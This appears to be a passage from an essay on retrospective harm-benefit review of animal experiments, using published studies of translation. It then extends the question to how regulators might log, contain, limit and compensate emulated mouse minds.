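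The assessment covers objectives, which can be much narrower than benefits. If the fear study clearly shows that the drug doesn't work, it has achieved its objective, even though no patient will benefit. Article 39 does not require the authority to repeat the harm-benefit analysis with the actual figures.

The assessment also comes too early to show whether a treatment reaches patients. In *Systematic Reviews of Animal Experiments Demonstrate Poor Human Clinical and Toxicological Utility*, Knight (2007) cites an analysis of highly cited animal studies. Those that led to clinical trials took a median of seven years to do so, and some took 15. Approval of the treatment often takes years more. Yet an authority may discard the file on an ordinary project three years after the authorisation expires, at most eight years after it began.

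### Seventeen German experiments

Researchers outside government have followed approved experiments for longer. In *Animal experiments in biomedical research* (2005), Toni Lindl and colleagues followed 51 applications that authorities in Bavaria had approved, according to *Why animal experiments are not necessary* by the campaign group Doctors Against Animal Experiments. Knight, himself a critic of animal experiments, reports that the experiments took place at three universities between 1991 and 1993, and that the applicants had claimed they might lead to advances towards a cure. He writes that Lindl and colleagues kept only published experiments in lines of research that had already confirmed the researchers' hypotheses, which left 17.

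They then tracked all citations of those 17 experiments for at least 12 years. Of the 1,183 citations, 97 were in clinical publications. Four of these publications directly compared the animal result with an outcome in people, and in all four the hypothesis failed in people. None of the experiments led to a new therapy.

The result is weak evidence about whether the research was worth doing. The reviews of translation found roughly one approved therapy for every 300 animal studies. At that rate, a sample of 17 would contain no success about 94 per cent of the time. Counting direct citations also misses indirect influence. If a paper from 1993 inspired another in 1998, and a drug company cited only the later one, the earlier paper would not be counted. Twelve years is also short compared with the 46 years of research behind ipilimumab.

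The study is better evidence about the applications. All 17 had mentioned a possible cure, so a committee could not have used the mention to pick out the useful ones. Knight reports that Lindl and colleagues wanted committees to refuse an experiment whenever its benefit was in serious doubt. That rule would end most basic research, including the research that later drugs depend on. A committee could instead ignore the mention of a cure unless the applicant explains how the experiment would bring one closer.

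### Six treatments in hindsight

Pound and Nicol assessed harm as well as benefit in *Retrospective harm benefit analysis of pre-clinical animal research for six treatment interventions* (2018). They needed treatments whose effects in people were already clear, so they took six from an earlier review and obtained 212 of the 228 animal studies it covered. These studies appeared between 1967 and 2005 and used about 27,000 animals.

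Six animal welfare specialists graded the typical procedures on the European severity scale. To judge benefit, Pound and Nicol checked whether the animal results agreed with the human ones and whether doctors now use the treatment. They judged the importance of the research by its quality and by how often other scientists had cited it. The quality was poor for all six treatments. They then placed each group of studies in a later version of Bateson's cube.

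| Treatment | Studies | Animals | Suffering | In use today | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisphosphonates for osteoporosis | 16 | 807 | mostly moderate | yes | acceptable where moderate |
| Thrombolytics for stroke | 97 | about 6,600 | mostly severe | yes | unacceptable |
| Steroids before premature birth | 56 | about 16,000 | mostly moderate to severe | yes | unacceptable |
| Steroids for brain injury | 17 | about 2,300 | mostly severe | no | unacceptable |
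| Tirilazad for stroke | 18 | about 760 | severe | no | unacceptable |
| Antifibrinolytics for bleeding | 8 | 668 | mild to severe | yes | no verdict possible |

Fewer than 7 per cent of the 212 studies were acceptable. Only six studies mentioned painkillers, and three mentioned any care after surgery. In the brain injury studies, researchers injured animals' heads, often by dropping weights on them, and found that steroids helped, but in people steroids increased the risk of death.

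Pound and Nicol stress that they were not auditing legal reviews, since most of the studies were done where or when no harm-benefit analysis was required. The six treatments are not a random sample. The panel also had to grade suffering from published papers, so it may have graded some procedures too harshly if researchers gave pain relief without reporting it. Pound and Nicol think this is unlikely, citing evidence that when papers do not mention pain relief, the researchers usually did not give any.

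The verdicts also depend heavily on the cube. Thrombolytics dissolve the clots that cause many strokes, and doctors give them to suitable patients within a few hours of the stroke. The research still fails under the cube because the suffering was severe. It might well pass under a score based on the number of patients helped, if the animal studies contributed to the treatment. Whether they did is uncertain, because the first human studies of thrombolytics in the sample appeared six years before the first animal studies.

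It is also unfair to judge the original decisions by what was learned later. A reviewer in 1992 could not have known that tirilazad would harm stroke patients, and a reasonable decision can turn out badly. The poor quality of the studies is a fairer criticism, because a reviewer could have noticed at the time that a study had no blinding or random allocation.

### Whether the next reviewer finds out

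The Directive does not require an authority to consult old assessments when it evaluates a new application. A laboratory's record of compliance affects how often inspectors visit, but Article 38 does not mention whether the applicant's earlier projects achieved what the applicant promised. The welfare body follows the outcomes of projects in its own institution, so it may remember them, but a committee elsewhere would have to search for them.

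The public record makes that search difficult. Pound and Nicol found that British summaries did not give the severity class, and that nobody could link the summaries to the resulting papers. The Directive, as adopted in 2010, also let each state choose whether a summary had to mention a planned retrospective assessment. The European Union tightened its rules on reporting and publication in 2019.

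Results often seem to arrive too late to influence the next decision. Eleven of the animal studies that Pound and Nicol examined came out after a systematic review had established the treatment's effect in people, though some may have started earlier. *Can prospective systematic reviews of animal studies improve clinical translation?* describes the same problem in the step from animals to patients, with examples in which nobody had put the existing animal evidence together before the trials. After trials showed that the drug nimodipine did not help people with strokes, researchers reviewed the animal studies and found no convincing evidence to justify the trials. Others reached similar conclusions about laser treatment for wounds and a booster vaccine against tuberculosis.

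To make their own results easier to use, authorities could record each applicant's forecasts in a standard form, count how often successes rated "likely" happened, and show that figure to whoever reviews the next project in the field. This would take years to become useful, and it would work better for forecasts that a project will meet its objectives than for forecasts that it will lead to a cure.

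An authority could check only the earlier steps in the invented experiment's one-in-a-million claim. For example, the laboratory might predict that if the edit succeeded, a named group would start work on an emulated human within three years. If the edit succeeds and the group has not started by then, reviewers should give the laboratory's next claim less weight.

### Logs of every run

An annual inspection would be useless for the hypothetical experiment, which could be over in half an hour. Inspectors would have to rely on a log, which could be far more thorough than an animal house's records. It could record when each of the 10,000 copies started, which edit it received, how many shocks it felt and how long it stayed afraid.

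Recording everything would take a lot of storage. Suppose each of a mouse's 70 million neurons fires once a second and each spike takes eight bytes to store. Two simulated days would then fill about 97 terabytes for one copy, and nearly a million terabytes for all 10,000 copies.

A laboratory could avoid this by keeping only the starting state, the inputs and the random numbers, which may be enough to reproduce a run exactly. But to see what had happened, an inspector would then have to run the emulated mouse again, including the shocks, which could repeat the harm. The laboratory should therefore record a few important signals throughout, such as amygdala activity and stress hormone levels, and save full detail for short random samples. Inspectors could check the log's accuracy by re-running quiet stretches, such as the minutes before the first shock.

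Somebody outside the laboratory must be able to read the log. A company would object that the log reveals how its emulation works, so independent auditors could read all of it in confidence, while the public saw only totals, such as the number of runs and the hours of simulated time. To expose later tampering, the laboratory could send the authority a digital fingerprint of the log every few minutes. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters an entry. It would not show that the laboratory had left something out of the log from the start.

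### Copies outside the log

Someone can copy an emulated animal without removing the original, so nothing goes missing as it would if a laboratory monkey were stolen. A researcher could take a copy of an emulated mouse home, send it to a country without review, or keep running it after the authorisation expired, and the official log would still be accurate.

A register could record every saved copy of an emulated mind, who holds it and when they deleted it, much as each laboratory monkey has a history file. This would help honest laboratories keep track of their copies. It would not help inspectors find unregistered copies, but it would make holding one illegal in itself, so inspectors who found one would not have to prove what anyone had done with it.

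Bostrom and Shulman go much further. They think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including by monitoring private computers. To protect privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind with full access. It would report whether it had found a crime, then erase its memories of the visit. Its code could be public so everyone could verify how it works. They concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

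Early mouse emulations would probably need so much computing power that only large data centres could run them. Regulators could concentrate on those centres, so inspecting homes seems excessive at that stage. If the hardware became cheap, regulators would have to choose between inspecting homes and missing some of the abuse. Using a mind as the inspector and wiping it after every job also raises the problem that inspection is meant to solve, because that mind may have interests of its own. An ordinary program would be a safer choice if it could do the work.

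Preventing copying would be easier than detecting it. An independent data centre could hold the only usable version of the emulation, run the experiments researchers send, and return the results. Health researchers already analyse some patient records this way. The data centre would refuse any experiment without a current authorisation, so researchers could not continue after their approval expired. The arrangement would fail if a single employee leaked the emulation. Bostrom and Shulman compare the piracy of a digital mind to kidnapping, which suggests much heavier penalties than for pirating ordinary software.

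Penalties would have to be heavy because inspectors would catch few offenders. If a secret run saves a company €1 million and one run in 50 is discovered, the fine must be at least €50 million to remove the expected profit. Rewarding employees who report secret runs could increase the share discovered, since employees are most likely to know about them.

### Rules that stop a run automatically

Software at the data centre could enforce a committee's limits. It could refuse to start copy number 10,001, cut off the tone after 30 seconds, reject an unapproved edit, and pause every copy when the authorisation expired. None of these rules requires knowing whether the mouse feels anything. If the authority withdrew approval during the experiment, the software should pause and store the copies until someone decided what to do with them, since deletion could not be undone.

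A rule that stops a run when the subject suffers too much depends on a measure of suffering that doesn't yet exist. A threshold taken from living mice would have the same weaknesses as severity grades taken from them. Behaviour would be a worse trigger. Bostrom and Shulman argue that a fairly simple program could learn to protect an injured virtual limb and seek out virtual painkillers, as an animal in pain does. A rule based on such signs might stop harmless programs and miss the suffering of an emulated mouse too frightened to move.

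Laboratories could also learn to meet the threshold without relieving the fear. If the software monitors one group of neurons in the amygdala, researchers will tend to favour edits that quiet those neurons, whether or not the fear has gone. The committee should therefore also keep a fixed time limit that applies even when every reading looks normal.

Retrospective assessment has the same limitation. An authority could confirm from the logs that the laboratory ran 10,000 copies and that 100 of them went on freezing for two days, but it could not confirm the application's forecast that the suffering would be moderate.

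### Saving copies for later redress

After an experiment, a laboratory could store an emulated mouse and make amends by treating it well later, which it cannot do for a dead mouse. Bostrom and Shulman similarly propose preserving the saved states of early AI systems that people restrict for public safety, so that people could compensate the systems once the danger had passed.

In the fear experiment, this would mean saving each copy at the end of its run, as well as the original mouse. Each revived mouse would still remember the shocks, so its carers might first have to treat its fear, perhaps with the edit that the experiment was testing.

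We can't say how much good treatment would make up for two days of fear without a measure of both. An authority could still require a laboratory to save the emulation now and leave the amount of good treatment to be decided later, provided that the laboratory paid the cost of storage and revival into a separate fund in advance. Otherwise redress would depend on the laboratory staying in business. The authority should also leave redress out of the harm-benefit analysis, or applicants would use a distant and uncertain reward to justify more suffering today.

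Storing emulated mice also carries a risk, because somebody could steal and run any saved copy. Deletion may be safer if the mouse was calm when the experiment ended. The case for keeping a mouse is stronger if it was left permanently afraid, but the saved copy then also needs closer guarding.

Recordings carry less risk, because nobody can run them as a mouse. If scientists eventually learn to recognise suffering in brain activity, they could go back to the recordings and find out what the experiment had done to its subjects. That check is impossible for the animals in the studies that Pound and Nicol graded from incomplete papers.
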